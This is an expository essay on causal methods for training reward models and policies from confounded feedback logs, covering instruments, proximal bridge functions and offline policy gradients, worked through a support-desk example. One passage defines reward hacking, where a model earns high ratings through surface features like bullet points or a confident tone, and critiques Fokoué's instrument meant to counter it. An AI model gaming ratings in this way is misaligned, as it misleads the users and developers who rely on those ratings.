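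Even a large archive of experiments supplies few contrasts compared with the number of dimensions in a language model's representation of text. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) uses 1,098 arms from 200 tests at Netflix. Comparing arms within each test gives at most 898 independent contrasts, which is plenty for seven indicators. But a reward model's internal representation of text typically has thousands of dimensions, and even a linear reward on that representation would need as many contrasts as dimensions.

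### What later work adds

*Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (Bibaut, Kallus and Lal, 2024), by researchers at Netflix, has since extended the method to nonlinear rewards. Its goal is to predict a long-term outcome, such as whether a subscriber stays, from short-term behaviour. Someone with a lot of free time watches more and is also more likely to stay, so the raw association overstates the effect of extra viewing on retention. A chatbot company faces the same problem if it wants to know whether earning more thumbs-up will keep its users.

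Bibaut and colleagues estimate a function h of short-term behaviour whose average prediction error is zero in every experimental arm. Minimising the sum of the arms' squared average errors gives a biased estimate when the arms are small. If the true average error in an arm is m, the expected square of the measured average is m² plus the variance of the individual errors divided by the number of users in the arm. Minimising the sum therefore also favours functions with small individual errors, which is what confounded regression produces. To avoid this, they split each arm in two and multiply the average errors of the two halves. The noise in the halves is independent, so the expected product is m².

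Since many functions satisfy these equations, the method picks the one with the smallest average square. Van der Laan and colleagues show that this function assigns a number to each arm and predicts a response's reward as the average of those numbers, weighted by the probability that the response came from each arm. Two responses with the same probabilities receive the same reward, even if one is accurate and the other is false. A developer who trained on this reward would get no guidance about any quality that the experiments had left unchanged.

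They prove that the approximation approaches the target as the number of arms grows, under conditions that require the arms together to cover what the target depends on. More tests of answer length, for example, would not help a developer who wants to reward accuracy. They also derive confidence intervals that account for the weakness of the experiments.

Chou and colleagues address an easier problem than estimating a reward function. They ask which of a few decision rules would have chosen the best arms in past experiments. Adding up the measured gains of the winning arms overstates a rule's value because some arms win by luck, and more experiments don't remove this error. They therefore choose the winner using one part of each experiment's users and measure its gain on the rest. On 123 Netflix tests, they estimated that a new rule would have raised cumulative gains by 33%, and the company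 adopted it. A developer with several candidate reward models could similarly compare them by checking which one would have picked the versions that users turned out to prefer. This needs far less from the archive than learning a reward from it, but it can only find the best of the candidates.

### Instruments proposed for language models

Loghmani applies instrumental variables to language-model training in DeconfoundLM-IV, a version of the correction for recorded confounders mentioned earlier. The method assumes that the outcome is a sum,

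y = g(text and other features) + h(C) + ε,

where C is a recorded confounder such as the price of a holiday rental. Cheap rentals get more bookings and are more likely to have "affordable" in the title, so a naive model might learn to call a luxury property affordable. DeconfoundLM-IV estimates h with an instrument, subtracts it from the outcome and trains the reward model on what remains.

Loghmani tested it on sports headlines with an artificial click score of s + 0.1p plus noise, where s is how positive the headline sounds and p is the popularity of the team. The aim was to train a small language model to write positive headlines, although mentioning a popular team also raised the score in the log.

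In one scenario, popularity depended on the team's region and was unrelated to sentiment. In the other, called entangled, negative news was more popular, so the formula for popularity also included −10.5s. The score weights popularity by 0.1, so this term adds −1.05s, which slightly more than cancels the true effect of +s. Positive headlines therefore score slightly worse in the log, even though positive sentiment itself raises the score.

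| Reward used in training | Sentiment, popularity unrelated | Sentiment, entangled |
|---|---|---|
| None (supervised fine-tuning only) | 0.476 | 0.476 |
| Observed score | 0.727 | 0.493 |
| Observed score, with popularity in the text input | 0.802 | 0.494 |
| Observed score, with popularity as a separate number | 0.822 | 0.521 |
| DeconfoundLM-IV | 0.842 | 0.850 |
| True sentiment plus noise | 0.881 | 0.881 |

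DeconfoundLM-IV performed close to a model trained on the true signal in both scenarios. The naive model learned almost nothing about sentiment in the entangled scenario. In the easier scenario, it mentioned East Coast teams, the most popular, in 1,190 of 3,000 headlines, compared with 531 for DeconfoundLM-IV.

The result is encouraging for recorded confounders, but hidden intent is a harder problem because the log does not record it. The log did contain every team's popularity, and the simulation simply added popularity's effect to the score. A regression of the score on sentiment and popularity together would have recovered the correct coefficients, 1 and 0.1, without any instrument. The models that received popularity as an input had the information they needed, so they probably failed because they did not learn to separate its effect from that of sentiment. Loghmani's framework also assumes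 that the remaining error averages zero given the recorded variables, which rules out hidden intent.

The instrument's role is also unusual because it has to shift the confounder, whereas the support desk's flag shifted the response. Loghmani does not say which variable served as the instrument. A team's region would be a natural choice in the simulation if it is unrelated to sentiment, because it affects the score only through popularity.

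Xia and colleagues (2024) use the term "instrument" more loosely. Their method, causality-aware alignment, treats the reward model as the instrument, and Frauen and colleagues cite it as an instrumental-variable framework that removes confounding during alignment. According to reviews collected by ACL ARR (2024), a peer-review service for computational linguistics, the method gives each training example a weight that depends on how much the reward differs between the current model's output and the original model's output. Xia and colleagues agreed in their reply that this amounts to scaling the loss for each example.

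A reward model does not meet the conditions for an instrument. It is loosely relevant, because it changes the responses during training. But it was trained on human judgements, so if hidden intent biased those judgements, it also biased the scores. Exclusion fails too, because the score is a proxy for the outcome and does not affect it through the response. The method may still be useful. In one comparison of models trained to avoid toxic text, the toxicity score was 0.049 with this method and 0.083 with standard reinforcement learning, and the output was equally fluent. This supports the weighting scheme but doesn't show that the method removed any confounding.

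*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (Fokoué, 2026) proposes using randomly assigned response templates as an instrument against reward hacking, which occurs when a model earns high scores through surface features such as bullet points or a confident tone. Random assignment makes format vary independently of content. Dividing the template's effect on preference by its effect on the response is then meant to isolate the effect of true quality.

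Random templates satisfy independence, but a template that changes only the format fails relevance and exclusion. It fails relevance because it leaves quality unchanged, and it fails exclusion because any effect it has on ratings comes through the format. If bullet points raise ratings by 3 points without changing quality, the ratio has a numerator of 0.03 and a denominator of zero. Fokoué's formula also uses the user's true preference as the outcome, but a feedback log contains only ratings.

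The same templates would make a good instrument for format. A developer could use them to estimate how much bullet points raise ratings and then subtract that amount, as DeconfoundLM-IV does with popularity. This would remove one known source of inflated ratings, as long as bullet points raise the ratings of good and bad answers equally.

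## How can two proxies stand in for the hidden intent?

A proxy is useful because it is a noisy sign of what the user wants, whereas an instrument must be unrelated to what the user wants. Proximal causal inference combines two proxies to recover the effect of a response, although the analyst never sees the user's intent. It doesn't require randomisation, so it suits logs that nobody designed as experiments.

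The method grew out of negative controls, which, according to *Identifying Interventional Joint Distributions via Extended Bridge Functions* (2026), are common in experimental biology and epidemiology. Suppose vaccinated people catch less flu but also break fewer bones. A flu vaccine can't prevent fractures, so the vaccinated people were probably healthier or more careful to begin with. Fractures are the negative control here, and they reveal the confounding. Early methods could correct for confounding only in special cases where the control was strongly correlated with the confounder. *A confounding bridge approach for double negative control inference on causal effects* (2018) developed a more general correction that uses a pair of controls.

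### Two signs of the same intent

Suppose the company behind the original support desk finds two more columns for its log, which still lacks the user's intent (U = 0 for a quick answer, U = 1 for depth). W records whether the user opened a detailed help page before writing, and Z records whether the user's previous question, months ago, was a detailed one. The agent saw neither. Each matches the user's present intent 80% of the time, and among users with the same intent the two are unrelated. (Z stood for the instrument in the last two sections. From here on it stands for a proxy.)

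The method needs U to account for all the confounding, so that among users with the same intent, the length of the answer is unrelated to how they would rate either length. It also needs two independence conditions:

R ⟂ Z | U, A
W ⟂ (A, Z) | U

The symbol ⟂ means "is independent of", and the bar means "given". The first condition makes Z an action-side proxy, which may influence the agent's choice but has no effect of its own on the rating. The second makes W an outcome-side proxy, which may be related to the rating in other ways but neither affects the answer nor results from it. Because the log doesn't record U, the analyst has to justify both conditions from knowledge of how the desk works.

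Comparing users with the same value of W, as if W were the intent, fails just as comparing users who sent the same kind of message did earlier. Long answers still look 12 percentage points worse. Comparing users who match on both proxies reduces the error, but long answers still look 6 points worse.

### A function that bridges the gap

The proximal method instead looks for a bridge function h(w, a), which assigns a number to each combination of proxy and answer. Its average among users with a given intent must equal the satisfaction rate that answer a produces among them:

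E[h(W, a) | U = u] = E[R | U = u, A = a].

For long answers, the satisfaction rates are 0.90 for users who want something quick and 0.40 for users who want depth, so

0.8 h(0) + 0.2 h(1) = 0.90,
0.2 h(0) + 0.8 h(1) = 0.40.

The solution is h = 1.067 at W = 0 and 0.233 at W = 1. For short answers, the same calculation gives 0.967 and 0.133. One of these values exceeds 1, which is possible because they aren't satisfaction rates. W misclassifies a fifth of users in each group, so the gap between the groups' average h is only 60% of the gap between h at W = 0 and h at W = 1. To produce a gap of 0.50 between the groups, the bridge function h must differ by 0.83 between the two values of W.

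Half of all users have W = 0, so the average of the bridge over everyone is (1.067 + 0.233) / 2 = 0.65 for long answers and (0.967 + 0.133) / 2 = 0.55 for short ones. These are the true values. *Causal Survival Forests with Negative Controls* (2026) sets out the general reason in one line:

E[h(W, a)] = Σ_u P(u) E[h(W, a) | u] = Σ_u P(u) E[R | u, a] = E[R | do(a)].

The final average involves only W, which the log contains.

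### Finding the bridge without seeing intent

So far the calculation has used satisfaction rates by intent, which the desk doesn't know. The second proxy supplies equations that it can compute. For any value z,

E[R | z, a] = Σ_u E[R | u, a] P(u | z, a)
= Σ_u E[h(W, a) | u] P(u | z, a)
= E[h(W, a) | z, a].

The first line holds because Z has no bearing on the rating once we know the intent and the answer. The second substitutes the definition of the bridge. The third holds because, among users with the same intent, W is unrelated to both Z and the answer. The result is the bridge equation,

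E[R | Z, A] = E[h(W, A) | Z, A],

and every variable in it is in the log. The desk's log would show the following.

| Answer | Z | Users with W = 1 | Satisfied users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 0 | 50.0% | 65.0% |
| Long | 1 | 76.5% | 42.9% |
| Short | 0 | 23.5% | 77.1% |
| Short | 1 | 50.0% | 55.0% |

For long answers, the two rows give

0.500 h(0) + 0.500 h(1) = 0.650,
0.235 h(0) + 0.765 h(1) = 0.429,

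and the solution is again 1.067 and 0.233. A developer who trains on the resulting scores of 0.65 and 0.55 gets the correct gradient of +0.025 at θ = 0.

The equation resembles the one for instruments, with Z as the instrument and W in place of the response. But the proximal method allows the effect of an answer to depend on intent. In the earlier example, where long answers helped users who wanted depth and annoyed the rest, the estimate from the flag was +0.07, but the average effect was −0.05. With the two proxies, the bridge values for long answers are 0.667 and 0.333. They average 0.50, and subtracting the 0.55 for short answers gives the correct average effect of −0.05.

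### Does every solution give the right answer?

The derivation shows that a true bridge solves the observable equation. An analyst needs the reverse, that whatever solves the equation gives the right average. Let g(u) be the error of a candidate h among users with intent u, that is, E[R | u, a] − E[h(W, a) | u]. If h solves the bridge equation, then

Σ_u g(u) P(u | z, a) = 0 for every z.

One way to finish the argument is to assume completeness, which here means that Z varies enough with intent that g must be zero if it averages to zero at every value of Z. Among users at the desk who received long answers, half want depth when Z = 0 and 94% do when Z = 1. An error that averages to zero in both groups must be zero for each intent.

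Shi, Uehara and colleagues (2021), in *A Minimax Learning Approach to Off-Policy Evaluation*, give another route, which allows the equation to have many solutions. It needs a second function, the action bridge q(z, a), which does for the behaviour policy's probabilities what h does for the ratings:

E[q(Z, a) | U = u, A = a] = 1 / P(a | u).

Suppose we average q(Z, a)(R − h(W, a)) over all records, counting those with an answer other than a as zero. This average is zero because, under the bridge equation, R − h(W, a) averages zero at every value of Z among records with answer a. Within each intent u, the factor 1 / P(a | u) cancels the agent's preference for answer a, so the same average also equals Σ_u P(u) g(u), which is E[R | do(a)] − E[h(W, a)]. The errors g(u) may be nonzero for particular intents, but they cancel over the population. So if an action bridge exists, every solution h of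 the bridge equation gives the correct value of E[R | do(a)].

The action bridge can also estimate the effect by itself. For long answers at the desk, q is 6.25 when Z = 0 and 0 when Z = 1. The analyst therefore averages satisfaction only over the users with Z = 0 who got long answers, which gives 65%. These users are an even mix of intents, like the population. The weights are rarely this simple, but they always rebalance the intents to match the population.

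Combining the two bridges gives a doubly robust estimate, one that is correct if either bridge is:

E[h(W, a) + 1{A = a} q(Z, a)(R − h(W, a))],

where 1{A = a} is 1 for records with answer a and 0 for the others. Suppose an analyst wrongly sets h to 0.50 for every long answer, the naive average in the log. With the correct q, the second term adds 0.15 and brings the total to 0.65. With the correct h, the second term is zero whatever q is.

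### How many levels must a proxy have?

When the variables take a few values, solving the bridge equation means inverting a matrix. For answer a, let M_a be the table of P(W = w | Z = z, A = a), with a row for each z and a column for each w. Let r_a list the average ratings at each z, and p_W the overall shares of each w. Then

h_a = M_a⁻¹ r_a, and E[R | do(a)] = p_W · M_a⁻¹ r_a.

For long answers, the rows of M_a are (0.500, 0.500) and (0.235, 0.765). If the rows were equal, Z would not help predict W, and M_a would have no inverse. If they are nearly equal, small errors in the ratings become large errors in h, a problem covered in a later section.

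M_a is the product of two tables, P(U | Z, a) and P(W | U), so both proxies must distinguish all the intents. Suppose a third group of users wants reassurance, and half of them open a detailed help page. A bridge that is right for the first two groups averages (1.067 + 0.233) / 2 = 0.65 in the third. If only 20% of that group are satisfied with long answers, no two bridge values can fit all three groups, and W needs a third level. That adds a third unknown, so Z needs a third level too, just as an instrument needs as many levels as there are responses. In general, each proxy needs at least as many levels as the intent has. Extra levels do no harm in principle. They can give the bridge equation several solutions, but *Causal Inference Under Unmeasured Confounding With Negative Controls* (2021) stresses that bridge functions need not be unique. The harder problem is that nobody knows how many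 levels intent has.

### Proxies from the past and the present

When a log records a sequence of decisions, it may already contain the proxies. Tennenholtz and colleagues extended a result by Miao, Geng and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2018) from one decision to many by treating the previous observation O_{t−1} as Z and the current observation O_t as W. O_t reflects the hidden state S_t directly, and O_{t−1} reflects it through the previous state.

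They assume that the behaviour policy chooses actions based only on the hidden state, that there are at least as many possible observations as states, and that the matrix P(O_t | a_t, O_{t−1}) is invertible for every action and step. They also need an extra observation from before the first decision. Their formula is the matrix calculation above when there is one decision, and when there are several it multiplies one inverted matrix per step and sums over every possible sequence of observations and actions.

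The matrices can't be inverted if the hidden state is drawn independently at each step, because the previous observation is then unrelated to the current state. Most of the instrumental methods for sequences, by contrast, needed the hidden variable to be independent across steps.

Tennenholtz and colleagues tested a variant that keeps recorded and hidden states separate, so the matrices only have to be as large as the number of hidden states. They simulated ten million four-step treatment histories in which a doctor's mood and impression of the patient influenced both treatment and outcome, with signs such as the doctor's written notes as proxies. In a typical environment, once the strength of confounding passed 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, ordinary reweighting wrongly ranked the new policy above the doctor's, while their estimate stayed accurate. They also searched for less favourable environments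 and found one where nearly non-invertible matrices made their estimate vary widely under strong confounding.

### Working backwards through the steps

*Proximal Reinforcement Learning* (Bennett and Kallus, 2021) replaces the sum over all sequences with a chain of one-step problems. The method starts at the last step, finds its two bridges and forms the doubly robust estimate. It discounts this estimate, adds it to the previous step's reward and treats the total as that step's outcome. Repeating this back to the first step gives the value of the target policy. The behaviour policy, not the target policy, chose the earlier actions, so the method corrects for this with weights built from the earlier action bridges.

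Their conditions allow several choices of proxy, and each choice limits what the target policy may use.

| Action-side proxy Z_t | Outcome-side proxy W_t | What the target policy may use |
|---|---|---|
| Previous observation, action and reward | Current observation | Current observation only |
| Observation from k steps ago | Current observation | The last k steps |
| A private part of the current observation | The public part | Everything except the private parts |

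The second choice allows a policy with a longer memory, but the two proxies are then further apart in time and less correlated. The third avoids this if the log contains something that the deployed system won't see, such as a test that a school ran only while collecting data. The private and public parts must then be independent given the hidden state.

Bennett and Kallus tried the method on a simulator of sepsis treatment with three decisions and eight possible treatments at each. To hide diabetes status, they recorded a random quarter of patients as not diabetic. The policy that produced the log, a nearly optimal one with access to every patient's true diabetes status, had a value of −1.799. The new policy was worse, at −2.275. They estimated the new policy's value from 10,000 simulated patients and repeated this 50 times.

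| Method | Average estimate | Standard deviation | Correctly judged the new policy worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proximal, automatic settings | −2.459 | 0.182 | 100% |
| Proximal, best single settings | −2.370 | 0.597 | 82% |
| Treating observations as the full state | −1.261 | 0.054 | 0% |

The method that ignored confounding picked the worse policy every time, and its small standard deviation would have made the wrong result look reliable. The proximal estimates were much closer but unstable. To get the first row, Bennett and Kallus ran 81 settings, discarded the estimates that fell outside the range of observed rewards, and took the median of the rest. This can be done in practice because it doesn't require the true value, but it is a rule of thumb. The simulator has 2,880 hidden states and only 1,440 possible observations, so it fails the counting condition that would help guarantee a bridge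 for any reward. A bridge may still exist for this reward, or an approximate one may have been good enough.

Shi and colleagues deal with continuous observations and sequences without a fixed end, where there is no last step to start from. Their bridge b(a, o) represents the whole discounted future and solves

E[b(A_t, O_t) | A_t, O_{t−1}] = E[π(A_t | O_t)(R_t + γ Σ_a b(a, O_{t+1})) | A_t, O_{t−1}].

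The factor π(A_t | O_t) is the target policy's probability of the logged action. It belongs inside the equation because the policy depends on O_t, which is also the outcome-side proxy. The equation can be solved as a minimax problem of the kind described earlier for instruments. Neural networks can represent b, so the analyst doesn't have to list the possible observations.

They illustrate the bias with two hidden states, two actions and 10,000 sequences of 100 steps. When the behaviour policy chose the action matching the state 75% of the time, the target policy's true value was 4.94. Their estimate was 5.01 and the naive one was 7.0. At 25%, the true value was 5.03, their estimate was 5.07 and the naive one was 3.01. At 50% there was no confounding, and both estimates were accurate.

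### When the behaviour policy reads the proxy

To serve as the outcome-side proxy, O_t must not have influenced the logged action except by reflecting the hidden state. This condition fails when an agent reads the user's message and responds to its wording.

The error can be large. Suppose the support agent knows nothing about intent beyond W, and sends long answers to 80% of users with W = 1 and 20% of the others. Comparing users with the same W then gives the correct effect, +0.10. The bridge equation still has a solution, but it gives satisfaction rates of 0.90 for long answers and 0.30 for short ones, an effect of +0.60. Both rates are possible, so the analyst could not detect the error from them alone. Applying the proximal method to an unconfounded log can therefore introduce bias.

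In *Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Actions Under Unmeasured Confounding*, Li, Han and colleagues (2025) let the behaviour policy depend on both the hidden state and the observation. This requires, at every step, a separate outcome-side proxy that the action neither depends on nor changes. They suggest that in medicine this could be a variable that privacy rules kept from the decision-maker, or one that became available only after treatment. A later section discusses whether chat logs have anything comparable.

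*Future-Dependent Value-Based Off-Policy Evaluation in POMDPs* (Uehara, Kiyohara and colleagues, 2022) uses similar equations for logs with no confounding, where the behaviour policy saw only the observations. Like Hu and Wager's work, it estimates a policy's long-run value when the state is hidden. The method looks for a function g whose average given the hidden state S equals the policy's value from that state, E[g(F) | S] = V(S), where F is the current observation and the next few. Past observations act as the instrument that identifies g. Several observations together can distinguish more states than one can, so a single observation no longer needs as many levels as the state.

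This was meant to avoid errors that grow exponentially with sequence length. Zhang and Jiang (2024), in *On the Curses of Future and History in Future-dependent Value Functions*, point out that g itself may grow exponentially, which would bring the problem back. They prove that g grows only polynomially under two further conditions. Roughly, the futures in the log must resemble those the target policy would produce, and the histories in the log must be informative about the states that policy would visit.

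All these methods except that of Li and colleagues estimate the value of one given policy, but training a policy requires comparing many. Lu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Pessimism in the Face of Confounders*, find all the bridge functions that fit the log about equally well, score each candidate policy by the lowest value that any of them implies, and choose the policy with the highest score. They prove that the chosen policy's shortfall from the best one shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n logged sequences, provided the log covers what the best policy would do. A language model has billions of parameters, so scoring candidates one by one is infeasible and training needs a gradient.

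## How is a policy gradient computed from confounded trajectories?

Hong and colleagues estimate the gradient directly, so they don't have to score candidate policies one by one. Their method adds a second bridge function at each step, and the average of this second function over the log is the derivative of the policy's value. As far as they know, it was the first policy gradient method for POMDPs that learns only from a stored log.

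### What each policy sees

The behaviour policy's choice of each action A_t depended on the hidden state S_t, but the target policy, π_θ(A_t | O_t, H_{t−1}), depends only on the current observation and the history. States and observations may be continuous, but the set of actions must be finite. Each step has its own block of parameters in θ. A language model uses the same weights at every turn, so its gradient would be the sum of the gradients for each block.

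The current observation O_t serves as the outcome-side proxy. As before, the behaviour policy must have reacted only to the state behind O_t, not to O_t itself. For the action-side proxy, Hong and colleagues use O₀, an observation from before the first action, such as the user's previous support ticket. This proxy can't come from the conversation because the equations hold the whole history fixed, which leaves nothing in it to vary. Once S_t, A_t and H_{t−1} are known, O₀ must carry no further information about the reward or about the current and next observations.

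They call this assumption mild because O₀ comes first, but that order doesn't guarantee it. A user who rated harshly last month may also rate harshly today, and the assumption then holds only if the hidden state includes that harshness.

O₀ must also remain informative about the state throughout the conversation (the completeness condition), which gets harder as the history grows. Suppose a user's intent never changes, and each message points to the right intent 80% of the time. After four messages that point to depth, O₀ adds very little, because the chance that the user wants depth is 98.5% if O₀ points the other way and 99.9% if it agrees.

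### Two equations for each step

The value bridge b_t(a, O_t, H_{t−1}) stands for the part of the expected future reward that comes from taking action a at step t. It already includes the target policy's probability of choosing a, so the total is a plain sum over actions, B_t = Σ_a b_t(a, O_t, H_{t−1}). With π_t short for π_θ(A_t | O_t, H_{t−1}), the value bridge solves

E[b_t | A_t, H_{t−1}, O₀] = E[(R_t + B_{t+1}) π_t | A_t, H_{t−1}, O₀].

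The right side is the sum of the reward at this step and the total for the remaining steps, multiplied by the probability that the target policy would have taken the logged action. After the last step, B_{T+1} is zero.

The gradient bridge g_t comes from differentiating this equation with respect to θ. The log's distribution doesn't depend on θ, so the derivative passes inside both averages. On the right, the product rule gives one term in which π_t changes and another in which B_{t+1} changes. With G_t = Σ_a g_t(a, O_t, H_{t−1}), the result is

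E[g_t | A_t, H_{t−1}, O₀] = E[(R_t + B_{t+1}) ∇π_t + G_{t+1} π_t | A_t, H_{t−1}, O₀].

Suppose a small change in θ makes a clarifying question more likely at this turn. The term R_t ∇π_t captures the effect on the current rating. B_{t+1} ∇π_t captures the effect on later ratings, since the question may lead to a better answer. The last term, G_{t+1} π_t, carries the effect of changing the policy at later turns back to this one.

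Theorem 1 states that, if solutions exist for every policy in the class and the assumptions above hold,

∇V(θ) = E[G₁] and V(θ) = E[B₁],

where V is the policy's value. Both averages involve only O₁, which the log contains.

The proof has three steps. First, given the state, action and history, O₀ provides no further information about the terms in the equations. Each equation therefore compares two averages over the hidden state, and completeness makes the two sides equal at every value of S_t, not just on average.

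The second step works backwards from the end of the conversation. At step T, the value bridge for action a has average E[R_T π_θ(a | O_T, H_{T−1})] among cases with a given state, history and action. In this model, the state and action determine the expected reward, and the observation is only a noisy measurement of the state. The average is therefore the expected reward of a times the target policy's average probability of choosing a. Summing over actions gives the expected reward under the target policy from that state. The same argument applies to each earlier step, with the value of the rest of the conversation added to the reward. The induction for the gradient bridge is the same, except that it also uses the product rule.

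The third step averages over the initial state, whose distribution is the same under every policy.

### The support desk again

With one step there is no history and no future, so the gradient equation reduces to

E[g(A, O₁) | A, O₀] = E[R ∇π_θ(A | O₁) | A, O₀].

At the support desk, let O₀ be whether the user's previous question was a detailed one and O₁ whether the user opened a detailed help page. The policy sends long answers with probability σ(θ) to everyone, so at θ = 0 the derivative of that probability is +0.25 for long answers and −0.25 for short ones. The satisfaction rates for long answers were 65.0% and 42.9% for the two values of O₀, which gives

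0.500 g(0) + 0.500 g(1) = 0.25 × 0.650,
0.235 g(0) + 0.765 g(1) = 0.25 × 0.429.

Solving these and the matching pair for short answers gives the whole bridge.

| | Help page not opened | Help page opened |
|---|---|---|
| Long answer | +0.267 | +0.058 |
| Short answer | −0.242 | −0.033 |
| Sum (G₁) | +0.025 | +0.025 |

The average of G₁ is +0.025, the true gradient, whereas the naive estimate was −0.05.

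The method can also train a policy that treats users differently. In one version of the example, long answers raise satisfaction by 10 points among users who want depth and lower it by 20 points among the rest. The policy has one parameter for users who opened the help page and another for everyone else, both starting at zero. The gradient bridge returns +0.005 for the first parameter and −0.0175 for the second. Following the gradient leads to long answers for users who opened the page and short ones for the others, which satisfies 57% of users, compared with 55% if everyone got short answers. A direct comparison in the log misses this improvement because long answers look 14 points worse among users who opened the page.

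### Solving the equations from data

With few possible observations, the analyst can solve the equations by inverting matrices, as at the support desk. Otherwise Hong and colleagues use min-max estimation, the approach described earlier for instruments. For a candidate value bridge b, let the residual be

m = b − (R_t + B̂_{t+1}) π_t,

where B̂_{t+1} is the estimate from the step after. The equation requires m to average zero at every value of the action, history and O₀. A test function f assigns a number to each combination of those three variables, and if m averages zero everywhere, then m × f averages zero for every f. The estimator solves

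min over b, max over f: (1/N) Σ m f − penalty(f) + penalty(b),

where the sum runs over the N logged conversations.

Maximising over f finds the pattern in b's errors. At the support desk, if b overestimates the satisfaction of people who received long answers and whose last question was detailed, f might be large for those cases. Minimising over b then changes b to remove the pattern. The penalty on f stops it from fitting noise, and the penalty on b favours smooth functions. The gradient bridge has a residual of the same kind for each parameter.

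The full algorithm repeats four steps.

1. Set both bridges to zero after the last step.
2. For t = T, T − 1, …, 1, solve the min-max problem, using the estimates from step t + 1.
3. Average Ĝ₁ over the log to estimate the gradient.
4. Add a small multiple of the estimate to θ and start again.

After K rounds, the algorithm returns one of the K policies at random.

Hong and colleagues represent the bridges and test functions with kernels, as weighted sums of similarities to the logged records. The min-max problem then has an exact solution, and the computing time is of order K d N² T max(T, N) for d policy parameters. The N³ factor comes from inverting N-by-N matrices, and the N²T² factor comes from comparing every pair of histories. They also suggest a faster approximation that takes one gradient step on b and one on f in each round, which would also allow neural networks.

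In their runs with two steps, eight parameters and 50 rounds, the algorithm took 29 seconds for 1,000 records and 227 seconds for 10,000. That is about eight times as long, far less than the thousandfold increase expected from the formula. One possible reason is that the large matrices depend only on the log, so a program can invert them once and reuse the inverses in every round.

Having many parameters may not be an obstacle either, because the gradient can be computed without fitting a separate bridge for each one. With kernels and fixed penalties, the estimated value bridge is a linear function of the numbers the analyst supplies. If every component uses the same kernels and penalties, solving for the gradient bridge gives exactly the derivative of the estimated value, which standard software for training neural networks could compute directly.

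The sum over actions is harder to avoid. Nobody can sum a bridge function over every possible text, so a developer would have to restrict the actions to a small set, such as a few answer lengths or system prompts.

### How many records does the gradient need?

Theorem 2 bounds the error of the estimated gradient, for all policies in the class at once, by a constant times

τ C T^{5/2} M_B M_F d √(γ log(T/ζ) / N),

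with probability at least 1 − ζ.

| Term | What it measures |
|---|---|
| τ | How far solving the equations magnifies small errors (the next section's subject) |
| C | How poorly the log covers what the target policies would do |
| T | Number of steps |
| M_B, M_F | Largest values of the bridge and test functions |
| d | Number of policy parameters |
| γ | Flexibility of the bridge and test functions |
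| N | Number of logged conversations |

The error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, as it would for a simple average, though very flexible kernel methods can converge more slowly. The bound grows quickly with conversation length because M_B itself grows like T², which brings the total power of T to 4.5. Doubling conversation length would require 512 times as many records to keep the bound the same.

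C may grow even faster. It compares how often the target and behaviour policies reach each combination of hidden state and history, and it also rises when the behaviour policy rarely takes some action. For one decision at the support desk, C is 2.5. Suppose a conversation has several turns, the user's intent stays fixed, and the agent picks long or short answers at each turn with the same probabilities as before. To cover a policy that always sends long answers, C must be at least 44 for five turns and about 2,500 for ten, because the agent almost never sends that many long answers in a row to someone who wants a quick one. So C can grow exponentially in T, even though the bound is polynomial in C and T.

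### How good is the final policy?

An accurate gradient doesn't guarantee a good policy, because the value may have several peaks. Theorem 3 bounds how far the best of the K policies falls short of the best policy in the class. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the bound is

(1 + 1/μ) × [√d T^4.5 / √K + τ C T^5.5 d / √N + √K τ² C² T^9.5 d^2.5 / N] + ε.

The first term in the brackets is the error from stopping after K rounds, and the second is the error from having only N records. The third combines the two and grows with K, so running more rounds on the same log eventually makes the guarantee worse. If K is proportional to N, the bracket shrinks like 1/√N, but it is multiplied by T^9.5. Doubling T then multiplies the number of records needed for the same guarantee by about 500,000. The number needed in practice may be far lower, and Hong and colleagues leave open whether a better bound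 is possible.

The constant μ measures how much the least important direction in θ affects the policy's choices. It is zero if some change in θ has no effect on them. This happens in the paper's simulations, where adding the same amount to the weights of both actions leaves their probabilities unchanged. The algorithm still worked there, so the condition is stricter than necessary.

The last term, ε, measures how well the policy's parameters can represent the advantage of each action, meaning how much better it is than the policy's average choice. Hong and colleagues define ε using the advantage given the hidden state, which no deployable policy can see, although they describe ε as shrinking when the policy class grows. In the support-desk example with opposite effects, ε is at least 0.06 for any policy that sees only the help-page record, while the best such policy beats always sending short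 answers by only 0.02. The theorem is therefore uninformative there, although gradient ascent would find the right policy.

### Tests in simulation

The first test was the two-state simulation described earlier. With 16 times as much data, the error of the estimated gradient fell fourfold for one decision, matching the 1/√N rate, but only about threefold for two decisions.

In the second test, both the state and the observation were continuous. The observation was close to the state 80% of the time and close to its negative otherwise. The reward was high when the action, +1 or −1, had the same sign as the state, but the behaviour policy chose the matching sign only 30% of the time. From 10,000 two-step records, the method found the best policy in its class. The naive method treated the observation as the state, and its performance levelled off below that of the best policy however many rounds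 it ran.

As expected, behaviour cloning, which imitates the logged actions, did much worse than the proposed method because the logged policy was usually wrong. A more serious limitation of the test is that the trained policies used only the current observation, although the theory covers policies that remember the whole conversation.

### When the log has gaps

Theorem 2 requires the log to cover every policy in the class, including bad ones that the algorithm may never visit. Lu and colleagues need coverage only of the best policy because they score each policy by its lowest plausible value.

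Suppose satisfaction estimated from the log is 0.65 ± 0.05 for policy A and 0.70 ± 0.30 for policy B. B has the higher estimate, but its true value could be as low as 0.40. The cautious rule selects A, whose lowest plausible value is 0.60. The policy selected this way always has a lowest plausible value at least as high as the best policy's, so if the intervals are correct, the loss from not choosing the best policy can't exceed the width of that policy's interval, however little data there is about the others. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025), an overview of learning from logs, contrasts this pessimism with the optimism that encourages exploration when a system can still collect new data.

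For bridge functions that are linear in d features, Lu and colleagues bound the loss by a multiple of √(C* T³ d / n), where n is the number of trajectories and C* measures coverage of the best policy. The bound also grows with the size of the bridge functions. It contains no τ, but weak proxies still increase it through C*, which is the average square of the action bridge. The action bridge must take extreme values when its proxy carries little information about the state.

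Lu and colleagues report no experiments in the main paper. Hong and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches by estimating the gradient of the value minus a penalty for deviating from the behaviour policy. They expect that coverage of the best policy would then be enough, but they don't develop the method.

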